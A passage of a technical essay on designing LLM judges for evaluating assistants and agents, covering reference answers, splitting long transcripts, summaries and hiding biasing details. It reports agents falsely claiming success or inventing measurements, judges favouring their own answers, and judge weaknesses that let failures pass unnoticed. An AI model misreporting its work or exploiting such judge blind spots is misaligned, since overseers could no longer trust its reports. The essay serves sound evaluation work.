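Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. References the judges wrote themselves helped little or not at all, as one would expect if a judge is comparing a response with its own mistake. Human-written references raised agreement with the experts to a useful level even for Qwen, a small model, which is consistent with the shared-failure argument. However, the experts had the human-written references too, so part of the agreement comes from using the same answer key.

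A model can write the reference, but someone has to check it. Krumdick and colleagues gave all five judges GPT-4o's verified answers as references on the questions it had answered correctly. Kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human-written references and 0.46 for none. When people edited the references to make them wrong, kappa fell to 0.21, well below the result with no reference. Wrong references aren't rare. Of the 40 references GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions, 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

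*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) removed material from the judge's context instead. Three frontier models graded 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam, using the official grading rules and a model answer. Agreement among the three, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. It fell to 0.57 without the rules and to 0.47 without the model answer. With only 15 essays, these figures are rough (the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from 0.54 to 0.91), and they measure how closely the models agreed, not whether their grades were correct.

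The same study has some evidence that a judge with good grading material doesn't need to be good at the task. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8 out of 30 when it took the exam, the lowest of eight models, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16. When they judged with the rules and model answer, their grades correlated about equally well with those of two of the three human examiners. The correlations were 0.48 and 0.75 for Grok, and 0.61 and 0.57 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

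But a model answer doesn't specify how many points to deduct for an omission. Three of the essays reached the right conclusion without citing a section of the law that is decisive in the model answer. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The three judges identified the missing citation every time and gave scores from 5.5 to 7. The examiners saw it too, but the grading rules didn't cover it. Whoever writes a question or reference answer has to decide in advance how such cases should be scored, or the judge will score them in its own way.

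### Judging answers about very long histories

Benchmarks of long-term memory depend on reference answers more than most benchmarks do. *LongMemEval* (2024) has 500 questions about a user's past chats, such as how many different doctors the user visited. The chat histories average 101,601 tokens, according to *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026). The judge is given only the question, the correct answer (called the *gold answer*) and the model's response, and it replies yes or no. When the developers checked their GPT-4o judge on questions that draw on several chats, it was right on all 30 answers from each of two models.

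Verdicts on this benchmark are steady. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, Chanhnourack (2026) had the same judge regrade the same 500 answers, and three verdicts changed. A judge from another developer agreed on 493 of the 500. Five of the seven disagreements were on questions the history can't answer, where the model should decline and there is no fact to compare. In *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026), four judges scored one system's responses between 66.8% and 70.0%.

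Other memory benchmarks use yes-or-no questions. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, which breaks each item into several criteria, including some for whether the response avoids relying on outdated information. The judge gets only the response and one question at a time. Agreement between every pair of judges was above 0.80 (kappa).

This is impressive for judges that skip about 100,000 tokens, but it's mostly evidence of reliability, because every judge will make the same mistake if the gold answer is wrong.

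That happens regularly on LoCoMo, another memory benchmark, whose conversations average about 16,000 tokens. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found 99 wrong gold answers among 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. One gold answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation contains only the words "this beauty" and a picture of a red sports car. The car's name comes from a search term that annotators used to find the picture. *LazyMem* (2026) reports a similar error rate, 19 out of 314.

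Checking the judge against human raters may not reveal errors in the gold answers. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about when a woman called Melanie ran a charity race. She had said "last Saturday", and the model under test answered Saturday, but the gold answer was Sunday. Two human raters followed the gold answer and marked the response wrong. The judge, which had a short excerpt with the relevant lines of the conversation, marked it correct and pointed out the discrepancy, which it could not have found from the gold answer alone.

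The wording of the grading instructions can distort scores as much as a wrong gold answer. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) prints a LoCoMo judge prompt that instructs the judge to be generous and accept a response "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". In the audit by penfieldlabs, GPT-4o mini used prompts from published evaluations to grade deliberately wrong answers. It rejected about 89% of those with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.81% of vague answers that had the right topic and none of the details. A memory system that finds the right conversation but retrieves nothing useful from it would produce that kind of answer.

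### What a prepared question leaves out

Some failures are too hard for a judge to recognise even with a prepared question. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues keep such items out of the public benchmark until judges improve. This makes the remaining verdicts more trustworthy, but the scores then leave out some of the hardest cases. An evaluator who does the same should report how many items they dropped, or have people grade those items.

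A prepared question also tests only for the failure its writer expected. If the dinner assistant swaps the peanut base for biscuit but keeps the rum, the tart passes the peanut question and still breaks the company's rule. A response can also pass without doing the task. For example, a refusal to suggest any dessert passes MultiChallenge's nut question because it contains no recipe with nuts.

A second question can close a known gap like this, but splitting a rubric may reduce accuracy. When RAND, a US research organisation, tested automated grading, a single rubric was consistently more accurate than separate judgments on each criterion. It seems sensible to add only a few questions, each for a failure that matters by itself.

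### Writing and testing a question

For the dinner conversation, the procedure could go like this:

1. Read the full record, including the system prompt, and list what a good reply has to do. Note where each requirement comes from. Here the reply must give a dessert recipe, without peanuts (the user's message about the guest) and without alcohol (the system prompt).
2. Turn each requirement into a question about the reply alone, and name the fact. "Is this recipe free of peanuts?" works. "Does this recipe respect the guest's allergy?" doesn't, because the judge has no way of knowing what the allergy is.
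3. Write down which answer is a pass, and decide the borderline cases. Does peanut oil count? Does an optional peanut topping?
4. Ask a second person to work out the requirements from the record without seeing the first person's list. If the two disagree, go back to the record. This is the main protection against a wrong gold answer.
5. Write a handful of test replies with known verdicts: a good recipe, the original tart, a tart with peanut butter under another name such as "groundnut paste", a vague reply with no ingredients, and a refusal. Include a good reply that looks nothing like the one the writer had in mind.
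6. Run the judge on each reply several times. If it gets one wrong, fix the question or try a stronger judge. If neither helps, give the item to human graders.
7. Run the judge on some real replies twice, once with the question alone and once with the question and the whole conversation. Where the verdicts differ, a person should read the record and find out why.

The last step supplies one of the runs missing from the MultiChallenge comparison. If the verdicts are nearly the same with and without the conversation, the evaluator can leave it out and save the cost. If the judge that sees the conversation keeps finding real problems that the other judge misses, the question is too narrow.

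## Selecting or splitting a long transcript

When the deciding fact emerges only during an agent's run, nobody can write the judge's question in advance. An agent can work for 200 steps and go wrong at step 140 by removing a search filter or overwriting a file, and its final message may not reveal the mistake. The judge then needs to see some of the transcript. If the whole transcript is too long or too expensive to read, the evaluator can select parts of it, split it and judge every part, or have another model summarise it.

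### Choosing files by name

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asked agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Each submission is a repository of code with a script that runs the experiments. The rubrics contain 8,316 small pass-or-fail requirements, and the judge, SimpleJudge, grades each one separately:

1. Software keeps the types of file that suit the requirement. For a requirement about code, it keeps source code and documentation. For one about results, it keeps logs and the data files the script produced, but no source code.
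2. If these files fit in the judge's context window with 10,000 tokens to spare, the judge gets them all.
3. Otherwise, the judge reads a list of the file names and ranks them by relevance to the requirement. Software adds the top ten files, or as many of them as fit.
4. The judge reads the files together with the paper and the requirement, and returns 1 or 0 with a reason.

The ranking in step 3 uses names alone. If an agent put an important function in a file called `utils.py`, the judge may leave that file out and wrongly conclude that the function doesn't exist. The filter in step 1 can cause the opposite error. A program that only prints the paper's published numbers could pass a requirement about results, because the judge can't see the code that printed them.

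Experts graded replications of five papers for comparison. Starace and colleagues report *F1*, which combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that the experts also passed) and recall (the share of the experts' passes that the judge also passed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

OpenAI's o3-mini achieved an F1 of 0.83 as the judge, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts, and cost about $66 per submission. The larger o1 achieved 0.84 and cost $830. Starace and colleagues put the cost of a human expert at $1,200.

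The o3-mini judge did best on requirements about results (0.94) and worst on those about code (0.72). Missing files could explain the low score on code, but code is also harder to assess than a table of results. Starace and colleagues didn't report a comparison between selected files and complete codebases, so it's unknown how selecting files affected the scores.

Even with selected files, the judge was expensive to run. It read about 50 million tokens per submission, or roughly 120,000 per requirement, because the prompt for each requirement includes the paper and the selected files. Merging the finer requirements into larger ones cut the cost tenfold and barely changed one submission's score, but Starace and colleagues also saw cases where merging worked badly.

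### Choosing screenshots by relevance

WebJudge looks at the content before choosing. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built it for web agents, whose records consist mostly of screenshots and actions. Runs by OpenAI's Operator often exceeded 100 screenshots. WebJudge works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task description and lists its key points. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
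2. In a separate call for each screenshot, a model describes the image and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. Software keeps the screenshots that reach a set threshold.
3. A final call receives the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the full list of actions, and returns success or failure.

Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge's verdicts with human labels for six agents on 300 tasks. The verdicts matched the labels 83.6% of the time with GPT-4o and 85.7% with o4-mini. Agreement rose to 87.0% when a small model trained for the purpose scored the screenshots. A judge that marked every run as a failure would have matched the labels about 61% of the time.

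With o4-mini, a judge that saw only the last screenshot and the actions agreed with people 79.5% of the time, and one that saw all the screenshots agreed 78.7% of the time. Xue and colleagues attribute the second result partly to overload. But that judge also saw the agent's final response, which sometimes falsely claimed success, and it didn't see the list of actions. The results by run length are better evidence for selection. On Operator's runs, both of these judges agreed with people much less often as the runs got longer, while WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high up to 80 steps.

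WebJudge takes its key points from the task description, so it can overlook a requirement that appears elsewhere. In the dinner conversation, where the task is to suggest a dessert, the key points might be a clear recipe and enough servings for six. A model that scored each message against these could easily discard the message about the peanut allergy. Scoring items one at a time can also miss an error that is only visible by comparison with earlier items. For example, a page of search results looks normal unless the scorer knows that the agent applied a filter two pages earlier and that the filter is now gone.

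### The best view depends on the question

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared several views of the same web runs. Experts labelled 1,302 runs by four agents for whether the agent succeeded, caused unwanted side effects, or got stuck repeating itself. In one experiment, a GPT-4o mini judge received the final page as a screenshot, an *accessibility tree* (a text outline of the page's elements, like those screen readers use), both, or neither.

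| View of the final page | F1, success | F1, repetition | Share of repetitive runs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and tree | 70.6 | 28.4 | 16.8% |
| Tree only | 71.7 | 58.3 | 46.4% |
| Screenshot only | 70.8 | 30.8 | 18.5% |
| Neither | 66.7 | 67.3 | 59.1% |

Including a view of the final page helped the judge assess success, but the choice of view made little difference. Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information in the combined view distracted the judge, but a gap of about one point is weak evidence for that. The effect on detecting repetition was much larger. A loop shows up in the sequence of actions, and a screenshot of the last page gives almost no evidence of it. With the screenshot in the prompt, the judge missed more than 80% of the repetitive runs.

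Without the page, the judge may also have to rely on the agent's account of what happened. One user asked for the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one. A judge without the screenshot accepted the agent's claim.

On these runs, with the same version of GPT-4o, WebJudge's precision was 73.7%, compared with 69.8% for the best judge that saw only the final page. The difference suggests that the intermediate screenshots contained useful evidence, though the two judges also used different prompts.

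### A simple judge that saw almost everything

Selection may be unnecessary if the material can be shrunk enough. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested judges on 931 runs by phone agents. People had marked 492 of the runs as successes and 439 as failures. The simple judge received the task, the actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots, but not the agent's reasoning. Each screenshot was at most 600 pixels on its longer side.

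The table compares it with a version of WebJudge adapted for phones and with A3 essential-states. A3 has a model break the task into sub-goals, checks each one against a sliding window of screenshots, and passes the run only if every sub-goal passes. All four judges used GPT-5-mini. The miss and false alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Judge | Tokens per run | Accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
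|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge | 3,500 | 90.8% | 14% | 5% |
| Simple judge, last screenshot only | 1,000 | 83.8% | 14% | 18% |
| WebJudge | 70,700 | 87.6% | 8% | 16% |
| A3 essential-states | 18,800 | 78.1% | 6% | 36% |

The simple judge beat WebJudge with a twentieth of the tokens, but it still saw every screenshot of almost every run, since only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48. Its win therefore doesn't show that judges do better with less context. It used fewer tokens because its screenshots were small, whereas WebJudge used most of its tokens examining each screenshot in a separate call to choose which to leave out before making its decision.

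The result shows that selection can waste money when a compact version of the whole run fits in the prompt. It provides little evidence about runs with hundreds of steps. The closest test limited the simple judge to eight evenly spaced screenshots, which removed some from 62% of the runs, and accuracy was still 89.6%. A sampler that favoured informative moments, such as typing or switching apps, did no better (89.3%), so evenly spaced screenshots are a good baseline for cleverer methods.

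The error rates lead to a different conclusion from the accuracy figures. Seeing the earlier screenshots greatly reduced the simple judge's false alarms but didn't help it catch more failures. In one run, an agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen. Most of the judges that Wang and colleagues took from earlier benchmarks marked this run as a failure because they relied too heavily on the final screenshot.

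WebJudge missed fewer failures than the simple judge but raised about three times as many false alarms. An evaluator looking for failures might prefer WebJudge despite its lower accuracy. But the simple judge's prompt includes a warning against being too strict, so rewording it might produce a similar trade-off at much lower cost.

### Splitting the record and merging the verdicts

Splitting a transcript lets the judge read all of it, one segment at a time, so nobody has to decide which parts are relevant. Meridian Labs (2026) added automatic splitting to Inspect Scout in March (version 0.4.20). Scout numbers messages continuously across segments, so the judge's citations still point to the right messages. Users can get shorter segments by setting a context window smaller than the model's actual one.

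Meridian Labs provides several rules for merging the answers:

| Rule | Merged answer | A suitable question |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Yes if any segment gets a yes | Did the agent delete a file? |
| Majority | The most common answer, with the last segment breaking ties | Which language did the user mostly write in? |
| Maximum, minimum, mean or median | That statistic of the segments' scores | How rude was the assistant at its worst? |
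| Union | Every label that any segment received | Which types of error occurred? |
| Last | The last segment's answer | Did the run end with an error message? |
| LLM | A new answer, written by a model from the segments' answers and explanations | What were the agent's main decisions? |

A majority vote across segments is a poor way to look for a single failure. If the agent deletes a file in one segment out of twenty, the correct judgment is outvoted nineteen to one. The "any" rule, which flags the transcript if any segment is flagged, would catch the deletion, but a single false alarm would also flag the whole transcript.

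Suppose the judge wrongly flags a sound segment with probability f, and its mistakes in different segments are independent. It leaves one sound segment unflagged with probability 1 − f, and all k segments with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The false alarm rate for the whole record is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With a 1% false alarm rate per segment and 20 segments, this gives 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

| False alarm rate per segment | 5 segments | 20 segments | 100 segments |
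|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |

To keep the false-alarm rate for a 20-segment record down to 5%, the judge could wrongly flag only about one sound segment in 400. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, which they probably aren't. A judge that misunderstands an unusual tool may flag every segment where the agent uses it, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer records. The formula then overstates the false-alarm rate for whole records, so it's better to measure that rate by running the judge on complete records that people have found to be sound.

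The "any" rule can also make one model look worse than another only because its transcripts are longer. If one model's transcripts fill five segments and another's fill twenty, a judge with a 1% false alarm rate per segment will flag about 5% of the first model's sound transcripts and 18% of the second's.

A3 has the same weakness, because one sub-goal wrongly marked as unmet fails the whole run. When Wang and colleagues required runs to meet only 80% of the sub-goals, A3's false alarm rate fell from 36% to about 23%, but its miss rate rose from 6% to about 15%. Alternatively, a stronger judge could reread each record flagged under the strict rule, in full if possible. This can remove false alarms, but it can't catch a failure that no segment revealed.

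### Failures that cross a boundary

Some failures don't show up in any single segment. Suppose a small judge has a window of 8,000 tokens, so Scout splits a 10,000-token conversation about dinner into two segments of at most 6,400 tokens each. The evaluator checks whether the assistant gave a recipe that broke a requirement the user had stated. If the requirement appears only in the first segment and the recipe only in the second, neither segment is enough to reveal the failure.

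The first segment contains the message about the peanut allergy and a discussion of starters, so the judge correctly answers no. The second contains the tart but no mention of an allergy, so the judge answers no again. Combining the two answers with "any" or "majority" still gives no. Merging with an LLM probably won't help either, because that model reads only the answers and explanations, and the judge had no reason to connect the allergy with the tart in either explanation.

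The risk of separating two pieces of evidence depends on the distance between them and the length of the segments. If the evidence is d tokens apart and segments of L tokens have randomly placed boundaries, the chance of separation is about d/L when d is smaller than L, and 100% otherwise. For evidence 5,000 tokens apart, the chance is 5% with 100,000-token segments and 50% with 10,000-token segments. Shorter segments may make each judgment easier, but they separate more of the evidence. Overlapping segments are guaranteed to keep the two pieces together only if the overlap is at least as long as the distance between them.

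A second pass can deal with many of these cases. In the first pass, the judge lists every requirement and important fact in each segment. Software combines the lists, and in the second pass the judge gets the combined list along with each segment. The judge that sees the tart now also sees the allergy. Scout excludes system messages by default, so the evaluator has to turn that setting off for the judge to see the alcohol rule too.

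### Judging one step at a time

The smallest practical segment is a *span*, a unit of an agent's activity such as a model call or tool call. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) presents 148 agent traces (structured logs made up of spans) in which people marked 841 errors. The traces average about 290,000 tokens for GAIA, a set of research questions, and 620,000 for SWE-bench, a set of software bugs. The judges' scores fell as the traces got longer.

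*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using GPT-5.4 on these traces. In the first, GPT-5.4 read the whole trace in a single call. In the second, it scored each span separately, sometimes with context from neighbouring spans, and also answered some broader questions about the agent's behaviour. Madvil and colleagues, who work for the evaluation company Deepchecks, developed the second method.

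| Measure | Whole trace, GAIA | By span, GAIA | Whole trace, SWE-bench | By span, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged spans that people had also marked | 29.2% | 82.3% | 7.0% | 86.0% |
| F1 for the type of error | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Traces too long to judge | 6.0% | 0% | 22.6% | 0% |

Splitting clearly helped the judge locate errors, but the first row probably exaggerates how much better the judge understood them. A judge given the whole trace has to return the faulty span's identifier, a 16-character string of letters and digits copied from a very long log. A judge given one span can skip this step because the software already has the identifier of the span it sent. The gap is much smaller for naming the type of error, which requires no identifier.

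The first row also doesn't show how many errors the judge missed. A judge that flagged only one obvious error per trace could score 100%. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), which also uses TRAIL, measures the share of marked errors that a judge finds, so its location scores can't be compared with these.

The human labels add some noise. Madvil and colleagues found a trace in which an agent kept making the same malformed tool call. The annotators sometimes marked the model call that generated it and sometimes the tool call that failed, so a judge could find the error and still lose credit for choosing the other span.

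One of the GAIA traces shows what span-by-span judging overlooks. The agent had to find two measurements in a YouTube video, failed, and made them up. The span-level checks caught a malformed tool call and the invented answer. They missed the poor search and the wasteful repetition of failed steps, both of which the broader checks caught. Even the invented answer was hard to recognise as invented from its span alone. The judge gave that span a low score, 2 out of 5, but wrote in its explanation that the numbers were correct.

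Merging is difficult here too. By default, Madvil and colleagues fail a whole trace if any of its spans fails. But people found at least one error in 144 of the 148 TRAIL traces, so even a perfect span judge would fail 97% of them under this rule. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports errors in 1,890 of 2,790 research runs. Many such errors are small, or the agent later corrects them. Span-level verdicts therefore help locate errors, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the run succeeded should ask that separately.

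Reducing the spans to an outline saves tokens but can remove the evidence. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a GPT-4o judge received each step's name, status and attributes for 143 TRAIL traces and had to find the faulty step. It never chose exactly the right one. Always guessing the middle step was right 10% of the time on the GAIA traces and 3% on SWE-bench. GPT-4o is old, and a current model might do better with the same outline.

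### Summaries and what they drop

A summary can connect distant parts of a record while keeping the final judge's input short, but there is little evidence on how well judges work from summaries. The best comparison is in AgentRewardBench. In a method called NNetNav, Llama 3.3 describes what changed between each page and the next, then judges the run from these descriptions. Its precision was 52.5%, so nearly half of the runs it passed had failed. A simpler judge, also using Llama 3.3, read the agent's steps and the accessibility tree of the final page, and had a precision of 67.7%. Recall was similar, at 82.4% for NNetNav and 79.0% for the simpler judge. The two used different prompts and scoring scales, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap in precision.

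Describing a single page in words did less harm. Lù and colleagues tested another judge, based on GPT-4o, with either the final screenshot or a written caption of it. Overall precision was almost the same (67.6% and 67.7%), but on VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on what things look like, it was 61.2% with the screenshot and 56.0% with the caption.

A summary of the dinner conversation might read: "The user planned a meal for six. The assistant suggested starters, a shopping list and a chocolate tart." This is accurate, but it leaves out the allergy, which took up one message out of more than forty, and the peanut butter and rum, which would have seemed like minor recipe details.

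Summaries of agent runs also tend to describe what happened, so they can easily omit a check that the agent should have made but didn't. And they can turn a claim into a fact. If a summary changes "the agent said it had applied the filter" to "the agent applied the filter", the judge no longer has a reason to doubt it.

An evaluator can reduce these risks by giving the summariser the grading question before it reads the record. The summariser should quote the relevant messages with their numbers, list the requirements separately from the events, and distinguish what the agent claimed from what the tools returned. Software can then check that each quotation appears in the record, and the judge can ask for the original message when the wording matters. None of this helps if the summariser overlooks the allergy, so the summariser needs to read long transcripts about as well as a judge that reads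 the whole record.

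## Hiding information that could sway the judge

Evaluators sometimes remove part of a record that would fit in the judge's context window, because that part could bias the verdict. Suppose the company behind the dinner assistant is choosing between two models, one of which is also the judge. Whether the tart is safe for the guest doesn't depend on which model wrote the recipe, so the evaluator removes the models' names. The system prompt is a harder case because it could lead the judge to expect a certain kind of answer, but it also contains the rule about alcohol.

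### The model's name

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that telling a judge whose work it is scoring can change the score. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed pool of 200, which left no writing style for a judge to recognise. The same models then scored the selections on a 7-point scale. Selections that a judge had scored about equally without labels were paired, and each was presented both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, while the true source of the selection had no measurable effect. In a repeat with full research proposals, the overall score moved by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale, and the feasibility rating moved slightly the other way.

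Labels with real model names can bias the judge more. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that false names could completely reverse a ranking and shift preferences by up to 50 percentage points.

Hiding the name is therefore sensible, but it doesn't stop a judge from favouring its own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer clinical questions from physicians, and then had each model rank all eight answers. For each answer, they calculated:

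self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Both terms in the self-preference measure concern the same answer, so a model doesn't score higher for writing well. On 200 questions, the average self-preference was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with the names shown. GPT-5.6 Sol moved its own answers up by almost three places whether or not the names were shown.

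The two experiments are compatible because Chae and colleagues removed every cue except the label, whereas the clinical answers kept their style, formatting and choice of evidence. A judge may like these features without knowing which model wrote the answer, or may infer the author from them, as *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) points out. The more reliable remedy is to use a judge whose developer has no model in the comparison.

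### Details about the experiment

The experimental condition is the version of the set-up that produced a record, such as the assistant before or after a fix. A judge that knows an output came from the fixed assistant may expect it to be better. Neutral labels and random order hide the condition from the judge. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, a judge rated how much two responses agreed with a user. It saw them in random order as "Response A" and "Response B", and did not know which one the training data marked as preferred.

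No one seems to have directly measured how much a "before" or "after" label sways a judge, but two experiments have tested similar details. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight judges then gave lower scores on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, though Llama 3.3 70B's results hardly changed. In a follow-up with one judge and one task, a warning to ignore the extra details didn't reduce the effect, so it's safer to remove them.

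In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the judges' prompt about the consequences of their verdicts. Three judges graded the same 1,520 responses under each version of the prompt. The largest shift came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It flagged 33.1% of one set of subtly harmful responses as unsafe, but only 23.3% when the prompt added that high scores would get the model being graded deployed to millions of users.

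That is the most extreme of 72 results, and some of the others were zero or in the opposite direction. But a keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments, so an evaluator who read the judge's explanations would probably not have noticed the problem.

### Framing by a user or interviewer

A user's confidence can make a bad answer look acceptable. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) gave models a counterargument to their own answers to multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 adopted the counterargument 36.2% of the time when it came as a user's follow-up message, but 26.5% of the time when it appeared side by side with the original answer for comparison. Six of the other seven models showed the same pattern, but GPT-4o mini was persuaded more often by the side-by-side version.

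These models were defending their own answers, so the figures don't directly measure how a judge reacts to someone else's conversation. Still, the figures suggest giving the judge the conversation as a quoted document rather than as a chat to continue.

Removing the other speaker altogether can make the judgment impossible. In *The judge gets flattered first*, the practitioner johnsonjamesk describes a grader for job simulations where an AI plays a client about to leave. In one transcript, the client names the problem and asks for a credit and a written plan, and the candidate simply agrees. The grader scored this candidate almost as highly as one who had worked out the problem. Without the client's turns, it could not have known that the client had supplied the answer. The solution was to tell the grader to use the client's turns to judge the difficulty but score only the candidate's. This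 separated the two candidates on a test set, although johnsonjamesk gives no figures.

The same approach works for a model under test that talks to a simulated user. The judge in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) sees the user's pressure but only records what the assistant committed to at the start and at a later turn. The paper then calculates sycophancy rates from those records, so the judge doesn't decide whether the assistant gave in to the pressure.

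### Bloom's redacted system prompts

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source tool from Anthropic that measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom's agents write scenarios to provoke it and play the user and any tools. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main metric is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

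Nobody knows how often an ordinary model flatters people in such scenarios, so Bloom's figure can't be checked against a correct one. The researchers therefore created models with a known difference. They used system prompts to give Claude Sonnet 4 one of ten quirks, such as flattery or treating inanimate objects as worthy of moral concern. If Sonnet 4 was already known to have the quirk, they used Sonnet 3.7 instead. For each quirk, Bloom ran 50 conversations with the prompted model and 50 with the same model without the prompt, and did this three times. The researchers ran the whole experiment both with and without example transcripts of the quirk, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

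Neither the judge nor the agent playing the user saw the instruction that created the quirk. That instruction contained the same description of the behaviour that the researchers had given Bloom to look for. A judge that saw it could have told the two models apart by matching the descriptions, even if the models had behaved identically. Success would then have been no evidence that Bloom can find the behaviour in a model that acquired it in training, without an instruction.

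With the instruction hidden, Bloom's scores clearly separated the prompted model from the baseline for nine of the ten quirks, with or without examples. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the baseline promoted itself about as often as the prompted model, so redaction didn't cause the failure. A judge that had seen the prompt might have scored the same behaviour higher in the model with the instruction, and so reported a gap that didn't exist.

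The separation comes from comparing rates over many conversations, and the judge didn't have to identify which model produced each one. For a quirk called contextual optimism, 60% of the prompted model's conversations scored only 1 to 3, according to Bloom's automated report. A judge that knew about the instruction might well have scored some of those higher. But the researchers don't report a run in which the judge saw the instruction, so we don't know how much bias they avoided.

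### When hiding makes verdicts worse

Material that looks irrelevant to the rubric may still help the judge. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva et al., 2026) tested models that answer questions about recordings. A judge decided whether each answer meant the same as a reference answer. The judge also received a transcript of the recording, although the rubric had no instruction to use it. The judge's agreement with human grading was 94% with the transcript and 90% without it. That is a difference of three verdicts out of 93, which could easily be chance.

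A real effect is plausible, though. One reference answer listed only one of the two properties mentioned in the recording, and the judge had marked answers wrong when they gave both. A judge with a transcript can notice such gaps at least some of the time.

*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also provides weak evidence in the same direction. Its judge graded answers to questions about research papers. Giving the judge the paper's title and abstract raised its average agreement with people from 0.832 to 0.841, on a combination of two correlations and a measure of pairwise agreement. The raters didn't know which model had written each answer, so the study hid the names and added background at the same time.

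Withholding the grading rules has a larger effect. In the Thai bar exam study, GPT-5.4 Pro's average grade rose by 0.87 points when Akarajaradwong and colleagues removed the official rules from its prompt.

A system prompt can also serve as grading rules. The dinner assistant's prompt contains the alcohol rule, which Scout's default settings would hide from the judge. A prompt can also contain a permission. If an agent deletes a customer's account, the judge needs to know whether the company authorised the deletion.

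Showing the whole prompt also has a drawback, because it can make the judge too lenient. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compares verdicts on a rule shown alone with verdicts on the same rule inside a full set. Almost all the verdicts that changed were more lenient with the full set. Many of the largest changes involved style rules, such as being concise, but three of the 20 most important rules in OpenAI's Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour) were also affected. Giving the judge only the alcohol rule should therefore make it stricter. That is an improvement unless another part of the prompt makes an exception, such as for alcohol that burns off in cooking. The evaluator therefore has to extract any exceptions along with the rule.

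### Deciding what to hide

The judge needs an item, or at least the relevant part of it, if two records that differ only in that item could deserve different verdicts under the rubric. Otherwise, the evaluator should hide it unless a test shows that the judge is more accurate with it.

| Item | Could it change the correct verdict? | What the judge should get |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name, when grading a recipe | No | A neutral label |
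| Model's name, when testing whether it favours itself | Yes | The name |
| Instruction that creates a quirk, when testing whether the quirk shows | No | The transcript without that instruction |
| Rule against alcohol, when grading compliance | Yes | The rule and its exceptions |
| An earlier judge's score | No | Nothing |
| Hints from a simulated user, when grading the model's own work | Yes | The user's turns, with an instruction to score only the model |

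Bloom follows this rule in its other evaluations. When it tests whether a model favours itself, it tells the judge which model is being graded. When it tests sabotage, it tells the judge the secret task the model was given.

Information removed from its usual place may still appear elsewhere. A model can name itself in a reply or quote its instructions, so the evaluator should search the rest of the transcript for the same information.

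### Testing with and without the item

A paired test grades the same records with and without the item and changes nothing else:

1. Choose records that people have already graded from the full record, including known failures and, in a comparison, records from every model or condition.
2. Run the judge on both versions of each record, with the same rubric and settings, in the same session.
3. Run one version a second time, to see how many verdicts change when the input doesn't.
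4. Count the records where only the version with the item gives the correct verdict (b), and those where only the version without it does (c).

The third step matters because verdicts can change a lot for unrelated reasons. *trajectory-judge* (2026) reran two judges on 400 records after a software update, with the temperature at zero. One gave the same verdict on 392 records, and the other on only 289.

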